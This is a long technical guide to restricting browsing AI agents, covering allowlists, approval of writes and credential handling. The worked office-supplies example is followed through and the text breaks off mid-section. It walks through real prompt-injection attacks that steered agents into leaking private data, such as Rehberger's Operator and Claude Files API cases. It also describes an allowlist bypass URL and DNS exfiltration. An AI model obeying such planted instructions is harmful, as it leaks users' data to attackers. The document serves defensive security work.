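# Restricting a web browsing agent: configured destinations, approval of external writes, revocable permissions and credentials kept from the model

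## What a browsing agent is and how it can be turned against its user

A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary words, such as finding the cheapest printer paper and ordering two boxes, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks and types until the task is finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome are commercial examples, and Browser Use is a popular open-source one. Much of their value comes from working inside the user's logged-in accounts, where they can shop, read email and pay bills, but the same access means an agent that goes wrong can do real damage.

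An agent's deployer, the person or organisation that sets it up, can limit that damage with rules that the model cannot change. The rules needed depend on how the agent works and how an outsider can take control of it.

### The agent loop

The model does not touch the browser. It produces text, and the trusted software around it, the host program, turns some of that text into action. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, describe the cycle that such agents run through:

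1. The host program captures the current page.
2. It sends the capture to the model, along with the user's task.
3. The model answers with a tool call: the name of an action from a fixed list, plus arguments such as an address to open or the number of a button to press.
4. The host program carries out the call in the browser, the page changes, and the cycle starts again.

A browsing agent has a short list of actions. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) lists navigating to an address, extracting content, entering text and submitting a form as common ones. The same action can have different effects. Meng and colleagues point out that a click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer.

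The capture can be the page's text and structure, a screenshot, or both. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Web* that this choice determines what can mislead the agent: one that reads only page structure may miss words inside an image, while one that works from screenshots can follow instructions in an advertisement's image. In either case, the model receives the user's task and the page's content as one stream of input, and nothing in it reliably marks which words carry the user's authority.

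### Origins, and why they do not hold an agent

Browsers keep websites apart by origin. Two pages share an origin only if the scheme (http or https), host name and port in their web addresses all match. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one origin cannot read or change a page from another, so a malicious site open in one tab cannot read the bank balance shown in the next.

The same-origin policy restricts websites but not the user, who may, in an example from the University of Washington, copy a bank account number from one tab and paste it into another. A browsing agent acts in the user's place. It reads a page from one origin, the text enters the model's input, and a few steps later the model can propose typing that text into a page from a different origin. The browser treats this as if a person were typing.

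In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. They built pages that embedded a second page from another origin and asked each agent for a summary. Only Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read the embedded page. The researchers demonstrated a theft of data across origins on Atlas and found the preconditions for the same theft in the other three that read the page. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such products protects users only as well as the agent resists planted instructions.

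Logged-in sessions make this worse. A browser attaches its stored cookies for a site to every request it sends there, and the site takes them as proof of who is asking. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes products that automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests the agent starts. This gives the agent ambient authority, meaning that it can do whatever the logged-in user can do without anyone having granted permission for the particular act. The extent of that authority depends on the installation. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, which inherit every open session, from agents that start a clean browser on the user's machine or run on a remote server, which have no logged-in sessions until somebody logs in.

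### Prompt injection and the three conditions

Prompt injection is text in a page or document that the model mistakes for instructions and acts on. Willison, the programmer who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that it should only have stored (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and the attacker is someone who got text onto a page that the agent would read, which can be as easy as posting a comment.

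Prompt injections already appear on the web. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 32,187 test pages around injections that a deployed browsing agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

An injection that makes an agent write a silly summary does little harm. Willison says an attacker can steal data when three conditions hold together: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can write, and it has some way to send data out. A browsing agent in a logged-in browser meets all three with its ordinary tools alone. It reads the account page and the attacker's page with the same function, and it sends data over the network when it opens an address or types into a box.

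### From a public issue page to a private email address

In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI. Each step of the attack, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, looks harmless on its own.

He first built a web page with a text box that sends whatever anyone types to its server at once, with no button to press. Then he opened an issue, a public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub, where strangers can post issues on most projects. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, reproduces the title. Its wording is that of a routine fix: combine the string "hello" with the email field from the user's profile on Hacker News, a discussion site. The attack then ran as follows:

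1. The user gave Operator the address of the issue, or asked it to investigate the issue.
2. Operator read the issue, found a link to a tool for combining text, and followed it to Rehberger's page.
3. It went to the user's settings page on Hacker News. The user was logged in, so the page displayed an email address that other visitors cannot see.
4. It returned to Rehberger's page and typed the address into the box, and his server received it.

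As a safeguard, Operator often stopped for confirmation before submitting a form, and Rehberger's attempts to make it press "Update" buttons generally failed. Typing hardly ever triggered a confirmation, and his attack exploited this. A variant aimed at the travel site Booking.com leaked a home address and phone number. Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI about three weeks before publishing. This particular scenario stopped working in the last week or so before publication, but he could not learn what had changed.

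None of the websites involved had a flaw. GitHub published a user's post, and Hacker News showed an account page to its owner. The same-origin policy was never broken, because the agent itself moved the text between sites.

### Why training and detectors are not enough

The obvious remedy is a better model, and models have improved. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written browser attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed in all 16 valid episodes per model, after excluding a bank task on which both models halted. That is encouraging, though zero successes in 16 tries is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 17% (the usual 95% bound). The larger problem is that the attacks were fixed in advance, while real attackers revise theirs.

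Chen and colleagues measured how much more often injections succeed when an attacker can revise them. They set up 1,024 browsing tasks, each with an injection found on a real page, and ran seven agents on them. When replayed word for word, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then let an automated attacker rewrite each failed injection based on the agent's response, up to a total of 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, to 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and to 95.41% against the weakest agent.

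Newer models do better but still fit the pattern. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set a team of cooperating attacker agents against Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 synthetic tool-use scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 queries per scenario, and in 34 with the full budget of 320. Attackers built on weaker models had succeeded in almost none within 150 queries, so a good score against this year's attackers is weak evidence of how a model will do against next year's. These figures need careful interpretation because the experimenters had switched off the defences that normally surround the model, and the attackers' goal in each scenario was one particular tool call, unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful. Someone who plants a product review never sees how a stranger's agent responds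 to it, but can usually obtain the same agent and test attacks on it in private.

The other common remedy is a detector, a separate model that reads each page first and flags injections. Detectors can flag clean pages and miss injections. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues tried as a detector, wrongly flagged 14.32% of clean pages in HTML form. If an agent reads 20 such pages in a task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8568²⁰, or about 95%. People soon learn to dismiss such warnings. A small detector that the same researchers trained wrongly flagged only 1.35% of clean HTML pages, which lowers the chance over 20 pages to about 24%. Its published accuracy implies that it missed roughly 2% of a fixed set of injections, but a real attacker who can keep trying will look for ones it misses.

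A model that can identify an injection may still follow it. Across fifteen models, in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack when asked separately.

OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge for agent security. Training and detection still help because they make attacks harder, but a deployer should not rely on them alone to protect anything important.

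Every restriction in the later sections relies on the same principle, that code outside the model enforces the rules. The model may propose any tool call, but the host program checks the proposal, or the resulting network request, against a rule the deployer wrote beforehand and refuses what the rule does not permit. An attacker cannot change the result of that check by wording a review more cleverly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that this kind of enforcement differs in kind from defences that rely on the model. Under sustained adaptive attack, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacks came from chat users targeting a model directly, so the numbers do not carry over to browsing.

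Enforcing a rule in code is not enough if the code doesn't cover every route the agent can take. Meng and colleagues tried to stop Rehberger's attack by forbidding the agent to navigate to Hacker News. In their preliminary experiments, the agent still reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result, because the rule covered only one of the browser's tools.

### The office-supplies agent

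Suppose a small office deploys an agent to keep its supply cupboard full. The agent compares prices at two online shops, Supplier A and Supplier B, and places small orders for paper, pens and toner at Supplier A. Before choosing between unfamiliar products, it reads reviews on the open web. It is logged in to the office's account at Supplier A, which holds the delivery address, past invoices and a stored payment card. Supplier B shows its prices to anyone, so the agent needs no account there.

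All three of Willison's conditions hold. The account at Supplier A contains private data, the reviews are untrusted content, and every web request can send data out. Keeping the agent off the open web would not remove the untrusted content, because the suppliers' product pages carry customer reviews, and Meng and colleagues count reviews on a trusted shop's site among the things an attacker can write.

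Suppose an attacker puts an injection in a review of a stapler. The attacker might tell the agent to paste the latest invoice into a "price-match tool" on another site, order forty toner cartridges, or change the delivery address so that the next order goes elsewhere. The injection might instead link to an imitation of Supplier A's login page, where the agent would enter the password if it had access to it.

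Willison's advice to users is to avoid combining the three conditions at all. This agent cannot follow it, since its job requires both the account and the reviews. Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents: once a page from one origin has entered the conversation, the agent may send requests to that origin only, and once content from several origins has entered, it may send none. That would block the leak to another site, but it would also keep the office-supplies agent from going on to Supplier B after it had opened Supplier A. The deployer has to write narrower rules, fitted to the task, and there are three sets of them:

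- **Destinations.** The deployer's configuration, typically an allowlist of permitted sites, settles where the agent's browser may connect.
- **Writes.** An action that changes something on an outside site, such as an order or a new delivery address, waits for a person's approval unless a revocable grant already covers it.
- **Credentials.** The host program fills in the password for Supplier A, and the model never receives it.

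These restrictions limit what the agent can reach, change and reveal, but they don't ensure that its answers are correct. A model can misread a price per box as a price per sheet with no attacker involved, and a planted review can be false. Trail of Bits used a planted document to get agents to recommend a nonexistent company, with no data leaving and no account touched. Such attacks are also easier. In tests by Chen and colleagues, revised injections meant only to alter Claude Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time, against 7.90% for those meant to change something in an application. If a false review leads the office-supplies agent to buy the worse of two staplers, at a permitted shop and within its spending limit, the purchase breaks no rule about destinations, writes or credentials.

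The restrictions also depend on the host program and the browser being secure, but Trail of Bits found many agentic browsers running weeks or months behind on security patches. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the restrictions do not keep page content from that provider, because the host program sends it the pages it captures, including the invoices at Supplier A.

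## Setting the agent's destinations by configuration

A destination rule offers protection only if the deployer fixes the addresses beforehand. The planted stapler review can then at worst send the agent somewhere it already had permission to go. If the model chooses the address, anyone whose text can sway the model can choose it too, including whoever wrote the review.

Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for software that hosts agents, sorts network operations by who controls the destination. It uses the example of a function named "fetch" to show that a tool's name doesn't determine how much access it has. If fetch always contacts one provider that the host program has fixed, it is an ordinary trusted service. If it contacts any address the model supplies, it amounts to unrestricted network access. In a middle case, the model supplies an address and the host program checks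 it, along with every further connection it leads to, against permissions recorded earlier.

### Four arrangements

The tightest arrangement is a fixed endpoint, where the tool takes no address at all. Suppose the office-supplies agent needs a tool that looks up prices at Supplier B. A programmer in a hurry might define it like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_supplier_b_price",
  "description": "Read a product's price at Supplier B",
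  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["url"]
  }
}
```

The description mentions Supplier B, but nothing holds the model to it. A planted instruction can get the model to call the tool with any address on the internet and to write private data into that address. Here is the same tool without the address:

```json
{
  "name": "get_supplier_b_price",
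  "description": "Read a product's price at Supplier B",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "barcode": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{13}$" }
    },
    "required": ["barcode"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The host program keeps the rest of the address, `https://www.supplier-b.example/search?barcode=`, in its own configuration and adds the 13 digits at the end. It has to check the digits itself before sending the request, because a model can produce arguments that break the stated pattern, and extra characters could add parameters.

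Fixed endpoints take programming time because someone has to write one for each job, and a lookup that extracts a price from a page stops working when the shop redesigns the page. They suit narrow, recurring jobs. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues from a year of running a browsing agent in production that builders should prefer specialised tools, with limits enforced in code, to general browsing. This is one operator's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the attack results on general-purpose agents.

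An allowlist gives the model more freedom to choose pages. The deployer lists the permitted sites, and the agent can open any page on them. This suits a job like ordering, where the site is known but the path through it varies. The deployer has to maintain the list, because shops load images, scripts and payment forms from other hosts, and anything from an unlisted host fails to load.

The maker of a general-purpose assistant cannot list the allowed destinations in advance, because they do not know what users will ask for. A separate component can instead choose a set of allowed origins for each task. It works from the user's request and never reads web content. The deployer then does not have to predict destinations, but the component is usually another model, so the restriction depends on that model's judgement rather than a fixed rule. Each new site also adds a delay while the component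 decides.

Finally, the model can be allowed to choose any address. This needs no configuration and is the only arrangement that allows open-ended research. It is reasonable for an agent that has no accounts, no private data and no route to the office's internal network, because such an agent can expose little if it is hijacked.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's browsing agent, called auto browse, is the best-documented example of choosing origins per task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names the design Agent Origin Sets. Under it, Chrome keeps two lists for each session:

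- **Read-only origins** are those whose content the model may receive. If a page embeds a frame from an origin that is not on the list, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model.
- **Read-writable origins** are those where the agent may also click and type.

If the office asked such an agent to check a stapler's price at Supplier B and order it from Supplier A, the natural result would be a read-only entry for Supplier B and a read-writable one for Supplier A. The agent could then type what it had read into Supplier A's pages and nowhere else.

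A gating function decides which origins are added to the lists. The planner, the model that reads pages and proposes actions, can request a new origin but cannot add one. For navigations, this function is a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that judges whether a proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so an injection on a page cannot reach it directly. Chrome applies the same test when a page moves to a new origin by itself. It also requires any address the model writes to be a known public one, so that the model cannot hide private data in an invented address.

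The gate checks relevance, so an attacker might still get past it by registering a domain with a relevant-sounding name. A critic that has never seen the planted review might well accept `stapler-price-match.example` as a sensible site for comparing stapler prices. A deployer's allowlist would block the domain regardless of its name.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version Google shipped tracked only the read-writable set. Without the read-only set, the design limits where the agent can act but not which pages can give it instructions or private data.

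Google launched auto browse on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The public source code behind Chrome shows how the gate works in practice. When the agent's tab is about to open a new top-level page, the navigation code in Chromium (2025) runs these checks in order:

1. If an enterprise policy explicitly allows or blocks the destination, that settles the matter.
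2. If not, a static safety list may allow or block the move from the current page to the new one.
3. If neither applies and the new page has the same origin as the current one, the navigation goes ahead.
4. For any other page, Chrome checks whether the site is on a list of sensitive sites and, if it is, asks the user, unless the user has already confirmed that origin.
5. If the site is not sensitive and the agent has already dealt with its origin, or Google's server has told it to, the navigation goes ahead.
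6. If the origin is new, Chrome can ask Google's server or the user to confirm it. When this confirmation is switched off, the navigation goes ahead.

The default in step 6 matters most. The settings file of Chromium (2025) turns on navigation gating and the prompts for sensitive sites, but turns off confirmation of new origins. With these defaults, a hijacked agent can open any site that is not on any list. Google can change the settings remotely for groups of users, so an installed copy of Chrome may be stricter. Comments in Chromium also describe a "dark launch" mode that requests validation from the server but only logs the response.

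The state of the read-only set is less clear. The same settings include an option to hide embedded frames from other sites in screenshots, but it belongs to a screenshot method that is off by default. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini read an embedded page, but they had asked for a summary, not a task on the web, so their finding does not settle the question. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but did not distinguish reading from writing. A deployer who uses auto browse should therefore rely on the read-writable set at most, and also write a list of permitted sites.

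### Where to enforce an allowlist

An allowlist takes effect only when code enforces it, and that code can run at several points between the model and the network.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument check in the host program | The address in a navigate call, and the task it belongs to | Clicks, redirects and everything that pages request by themselves |
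| Setting in the browser automation tool | Navigations and most requests from pages in that browser | Traffic from other programs, and some unusual connection types |
| Browser extension | Web requests in the browser profile where it runs | Other profiles and programs; the user can usually switch it off |
| Enterprise browser policy | In Chrome's navigation code, each top-level page that the agent opens | Embedded frames, and the images and scripts that a page loads |
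| Outbound proxy or firewall | The host name of each web connection leaving the machine, from any program | The path and content of encrypted requests, and the task they serve |

An argument check takes a few lines to write but covers the least. This kind of rule failed when Meng and colleagues' agent reached a forbidden site by clicking a search result, because the click included no address for the rule to check.

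Settings in the automation tool can restrict more of the browser's traffic. The *Security* documentation for agent-browser, a command-line tool through which models drive a browser, describes an allowlist that covers navigations as well as the scripts, images and data that pages request. The tool refuses to apply the list to an existing Chrome profile, a saved session or a browser that is already open, because pages there might run before its controls are in place. A deployer therefore cannot use the allowlist with the browser in which the office manager is logged in to everything. The agent has to start with a clean browser and log in only where it needs to, which also removes much of its ambient authority.

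Extensions suit an agent that must work in a user's everyday browser. An extension can block requests from any page in its profile, including those triggered by a click. An administrator has to install the extension by policy to stop the user from removing it.

Companies that manage Chrome centrally can restrict auto browse without extra software. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists GeminiActOnWebSettings and GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs among the relevant policies. The entries are best kept narrow, because Chromium checks for explicit permission first and skips its other navigation checks if it finds it. For example, if an administrator explicitly allows a bank's site, the agent can open it without the prompt that Chrome shows for sensitive sites.

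A proxy sits outside the browser, so it still works if the browser's own controls fail. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes one built for coding agents that run in automated jobs. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network settings. Rules in the operating system redirect its web traffic to a proxy, which reads the host name from the unencrypted opening of each connection. The proxy refuses any host on its blocklist and, of the rest, allows only those on its allowlist. A deployer can allow every host under `example.com` except an internal one. Other rules, outside the container, drop all other traffic except name lookups to chosen servers.

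In this default mode the proxy can read the host name but not the page. GitHub also offers a mode in which the proxy decrypts and re-encrypts each request, so that a rule can permit only certain paths on a site. This mode has serious drawbacks for a logged-in browser, because the proxy can then read passwords and session cookies, and programs that accept only a site's original certificate stop working.

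A sensible deployment enforces the destination list twice, once in the browser, where code can inspect the full address, and once at a proxy that handles traffic from every program on the machine.

### How destination rules fail

Browser Use, the open-source agent, shows how a small mistake in comparing host names can undo an allowlist. Mudryi and colleagues examined version 0.1.44, configured it to permit only `example.com`, and gave it this address:

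`https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`

In a web address, anything between the two slashes and an @ sign is a user name and password, and the host follows the @ sign. Browser Use took the text after the slashes and kept only the part before the first colon, to remove the port number. That left `example.com`, which was on the allowlist. The browser parsed the address correctly and went to `localhost`, the machine it was running on. An attacker could use the same trick to reach any host. Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, partly because the allowlist was the software's only protection of its kind. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45.

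The check can avoid such errors by parsing the address with a standard library, taking the host from the parsed result, and refusing any address that contains a user name. If it tests only whether the host ends in `supplier-a.example`, it also accepts `notsupplier-a.example`, which anyone can register. Browser Use avoided that mistake by requiring a dot before the permitted name. The comparison should also include the scheme and port. Under Grida's rule, a permission covers one exact combination of scheme, host and port.

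An allowlist entry can also match correctly and still be too broad. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* uses `.amazonaws.com` in a sample allowlist, then warns that it covers public storage and other services that AWS customers run. An attacker can become a customer and run a service that the allowlist permits. Any wildcard that covers rentable hosting has the same problem.

A server can redirect a request to another address, and the browser normally follows the redirect without involving the model. If the rule covers only the first address, a permitted site can send the agent to a forbidden one. Grida requires the host program to authorise every redirect again before sending anything, and to strip credentials when a redirect leads to a different origin.

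Opening one page can trigger dozens of requests for images, fonts, scripts and frames, and any of them can carry data out in its URL. agent-browser therefore also blocks these requests when their host is not on the list. This breaks many pages, because sites commonly keep such files on separate content delivery networks (CDNs). The deployer has to add those hosts, ideally only for loading files, not for the agent to visit. A CDN that serves anyone's files is riskier to add than one that belongs to the site.

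**WebSockets and WebRTC.** A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that a page and a server can exchange messages at any time. agent-browser blocks WebSockets to unlisted hosts by replacing the browser function that creates them. Its documentation calls this best-effort, because a script could restore the original function, and recommends denying the tool's "eval" action, which runs scripts in the page. WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, can send traffic that bypasses the browser's normal request handling, so agent-browser disables WebRTC connections while an allowlist is active. A proxy handles WebSockets more simply, since each one begins as an ordinary web connection to a named host. GitHub's firewall drops all non-web traffic, including WebRTC's usual traffic.

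**Name lookups.** Before connecting to a host, a computer looks up its numeric IP address in the domain name system (DNS). This lookup can leak data even if the firewall then blocks the connection. If a hijacked agent opens `https://SECRET.attacker.example`, the lookup delivers the secret to whoever runs the name server for `attacker.example`. A host name can be up to 253 characters long. If about 230 of those carry data, at five bits each, one lookup carries roughly 140 bytes, so a 2,000-byte invoice fits into 15 lookups.

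GitHub's firewall permits DNS lookups only through trusted servers, which are Google's by default. This stops an agent from querying an attacker's server directly, but the agent can still leak a secret in a host name. When a public DNS server has no record of a name, it queries the name server responsible for it, so the attacker's server receives the secret from Google. AWS recommends a DNS firewall that filters by name. Another solution is to configure the browser to send host names to a proxy without looking them up, and to have the proxy check each name against the allowlist before looking it up.

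AWS points out two more gaps in firewalls that read the host name from the opening of a connection. A program can skip the name lookup and connect directly to an IP address, or it can announce a permitted name while connecting somewhere else. Forging the name requires control of the browser or another program on the machine, so it matters more for an agent that can run commands than for one that can only click and type. A proxy that looks up the name and opens the connection itself prevents the mismatch, because the client no longer chooses the IP address.

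Private IP addresses lead to the local machine or the local network. In an office, they might lead to the router's settings page, a printer or a file server. An outsider can't reach these, but the agent can because its browser runs inside the network. Grida requires an explicit permission for such addresses. It also requires the host program to look up a name once and connect to the address it checked. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a domain can answer the first lookup with a harmless public address and the next with the router's. An allowlist of known shops makes this attack difficult, since the attacker would have to control a shop's DNS records. An agent that can visit any address depends entirely on the check.

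If a company's own proxy does the lookup, the host program never receives the final IP address. Grida says that the program must not claim to protect local addresses in that case, because the proxy has to protect them. For its own agent, Chromium (2025) lists numeric IP addresses and lookalike domains among the reasons for blocking a page.

### Checking every hop and refusing by default

Suppose Supplier A's site counts clicks on outside links by sending them through a page of its own, and the planted stapler review contains such a link. The attack could run as follows:

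1. The model asks to click element 14. There is no address in the call, so the argument check passes it.
2. The browser requests `www.supplier-a.example/out?id=77`, which is on the allowlist.
3. Supplier A's server replies with a redirect to `price-match.example`.
4. The browser prepares to open `price-match.example`.

Only a check at step 4 stops the agent from reaching a forbidden address. The rule therefore has to run each time the browser is about to send a request, whether the agent typed the address, clicked a search result or followed a redirect.

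The check should refuse any destination that no rule mentions. A list of forbidden sites cannot keep up with attackers, who can register a new domain in minutes. Access should also stay blocked when a component breaks. In GitHub's design, if the proxy crashes, connections time out instead of bypassing it. The network opens only if the rules outside the container are removed, which requires full administrative control of the host machine. Similarly, a Google site check in Chromium ends by refusing access if no list or service has given an answer, with the Comment "Fail closed" in the code.

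A common flaw is to treat an empty allowlist as permission to visit any address. The Browser Use code that Mudryi and colleagues examined did this, so a mistake that emptied the list also removed the restriction. agent-browser reports an error if given an allowlist with no domains. It also stores the list with the session and reapplies it after a crash.

The defaults of current products differ widely, and deployers should look them up:

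- **Codex**, OpenAI's coding agent, has no internet access in its cloud version until somebody enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Setup scripts run with full access before the agent takes over. Users can then permit chosen domains, or a preset of 71 that includes `github.com` and `google.com`. They can also limit the agent to the request types GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only retrieve information, although an address can still carry data out.
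- **GitHub's agent firewall** refuses every domain that the deployer has not listed.
- **agent-browser** restricts no destinations until the deployer turns the allowlist on.

### Keeping the configuration out of the agent's reach

A restriction holds only if the agent cannot change it. Suppose the allowlist is a text file in the folder where the agent saves its downloads and notes. An injected instruction could then lead the agent to add the attacker's site to the file before visiting it. Every later check would work correctly and still approve the visit. According to Grida's document, a saved setting is not a permission by itself. If untrusted content can influence the setting, the host program has to show a person the exact destination and get their confirmation before the setting takes effect.

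agent-browser handles this by distrusting the configuration file that it finds in the current project folder. From that file it accepts only 11 settings, such as colour scheme and screenshot quality, and ignores the rest with a warning. Security settings must come from the user's home folder or from a file that the deployer names explicitly. There is a trap here for deployers too. One who writes the allowlist into the project file gets a warning and a browser with no restrictions.

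Moving the file is not enough if the agent can run commands under the same user account, because it can then edit the home folder as well. With agent-browser, the agent may be able to escape the allowlist without editing any files. A running session cannot drop its allowlist, but closing the session removes it, and the next session starts without one unless the deployer's configuration supplies it again. The model should therefore get only tools such as navigate, click and type, while the host program starts and closes the browser. Before the agent starts, GitHub similarly removes its container's ability to change network rules.

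The deployer should keep the allowlist in a file owned by a different user account from the agent's, or on the machine that runs the proxy. The agent can still report that it needs a site missing from the list. A person then checks the full host name, not only the agent's explanation, and decides whether to add the site.

### Destination rules for the office-supplies agent

In the original setup, a single agent had access to the account at Supplier A and also read reviews on the open web. No allowlist can suit both tasks, because reviews may appear on any site. The deployer can split the work into three components that share no browser, cookies or conversation.

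| Component | What the model supplies | Permitted destinations | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | Clicks, text and addresses | Supplier A's shop and login hosts; its CDN host for files only | Supplier A |
| Supplier B price lookup | One barcode | One fixed search address at Supplier B | None |
| Review reader | Any web address | The public web, without private addresses | None |

The ordering agent's list might have three entries: `https://www.supplier-a.example`, `https://login.supplier-a.example` and, for images and scripts only, `https://static.supplier-a.example`. It contains no wildcards. If the deployer discovers during a trial order that the payment page embeds a frame from a card processor, they have to permit that host inside the payment page. The host program checks every request in the browser, and a proxy outside the browser checks host names again. The proxy also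 does the name lookups, so an unlisted name never reaches a DNS server.

The ordering agent gets Supplier B's prices through the fixed tool. The host program extracts each price and returns it as a number, so text on Supplier B's pages never enters the agent's conversation.

The review reader needs stricter limits on what passes between it and the ordering agent than on where it browses. If the ordering agent could send free text, a hijacked one could pass along an invoice and ask the reader to publish it. The ordering agent therefore sends only barcodes, up to five at a time. The host program accepts a barcode only if it appears in a copy of Supplier A's catalogue, because otherwise a hijacked model could format other numbers as barcodes. The same check applies to the Supplier B tool.

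The reader's answers need limits too, because it reads untrusted pages and an injection may control what it writes. For each barcode, it returns a score from 1 to 5 and the number of reviews it read. The host program discards anything else, although a planted review can still distort the score. The ordering agent doesn't receive the reasons for the score. If the office manager wants them, the host program can show the manager the reader's summary as plain text with no working links, without passing it to the ordering agent.

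The ordering agent still reads customer reviews on Supplier A's product pages, so the injection in the stapler review can reach it. If the injected instruction is to paste an invoice into a price-match tool on another site, the browser blocks that site. It blocks the imitation login page for the same reason. But the order for forty toner cartridges and the new delivery address both go to Supplier A, so the destination rules allow them.

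## How data can leave through permitted addresses

An allowlist limits which hosts the agent can contact, but it doesn't control who can read the data sent to them or which addresses on those hosts the agent requests. A hijacked agent can therefore leak data without breaking a destination rule. It can send the data to an allowed site where the attacker has an account, put it in a URL it requests, or open harmless pages in an order that encodes it.

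### Sites that strangers share

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access. In 2025 the sandbox's default settings permitted connections to `api.anthropic.com`, where programs send requests to Anthropic's models. Anyone can register an account at that address, as mbgsec's *Claude Pirate* (2025) points out. Rehberger, who had earlier attacked Operator, wrote an injection that contained a key to his own account and told Claude to use it to upload files through a storage service called the Files API. The files ended up in his account. The attack was not reliable, and for a long stretch Claude refused to follow the injection, especially when it contained a visible key.

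In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger argues that the default network settings were a security vulnerability, not just a safety issue, and proposes that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's own account. According to Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, the route still worked in January 2026, when the security firm PromptArmor used it to take files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* describes another attack, by Oasis Security, that also relied on the Files API. By then Anthropic had fixed the injection that started the attack but was still working on the remaining problems.

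The email program Superhuman had a similar flaw that involved no file upload. Its pages could load images only from approved domains, including `docs.google.com`. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can save answers contained in the address of a page request. An injection in an email got Superhuman's assistant to add an image whose address pointed to the attacker's form and contained the contents of dozens of other emails. When the program tried to load the image, it submitted the form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

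A well-known name is therefore little help in judging a domain. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) offers several questions to ask instead, and other incidents suggest two more, about forwarding and ownership. A deployer can go through them before adding an entry:

- **Can strangers publish there?** Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main library of JavaScript code, or a file on GitHub. An injection can get an agent to publish private data in either place.
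- **Can a customer obtain an address there and watch what reaches it?** The default allowlist of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.
- **Can the request itself name the account or form that receives the data?** Anthropic's API and Google Forms both work this way.
- **Does the site forward visitors to other sites?** If it does, every redirect needs its own check.
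- **Who controls the domain, and will they keep it?** Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data. Salesforce then corrected its list and restricted the links that its agent could produce.
- **Would a narrower entry do?** One exact host is safer than a wildcard, and a single path on that host is safer still.

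Few large platforms pass. Suppose the office manager keeps the shopping list in a Google spreadsheet and wants `docs.google.com` on the ordering agent's allowlist. The deployer should refuse and instead have the host program read that one spreadsheet through a fixed endpoint and pass the items to the agent. Supplier A's own site also fails the first question, because customers can post reviews there. The agent needs that site to do its job, so the write rules have to control what the agent can post there.

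### Checking the exact address

Opening a web address sends the whole address to the site's server, which commonly records it. If a hijacked agent opens `https://price-match.example/check?total=486.20`, the site's operator learns the invoice total, even if the page does not exist. An allowlist blocks this request but does not suit open-ended research.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a different rule for ChatGPT. It explains that a list of trusted sites was not enough because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces frequent warnings. Tenable (2025) had demonstrated the redirect problem on an earlier version of ChatGPT's address check, which accepted the `bing.com` links that Bing uses to forward visitors to the sites in its search results.

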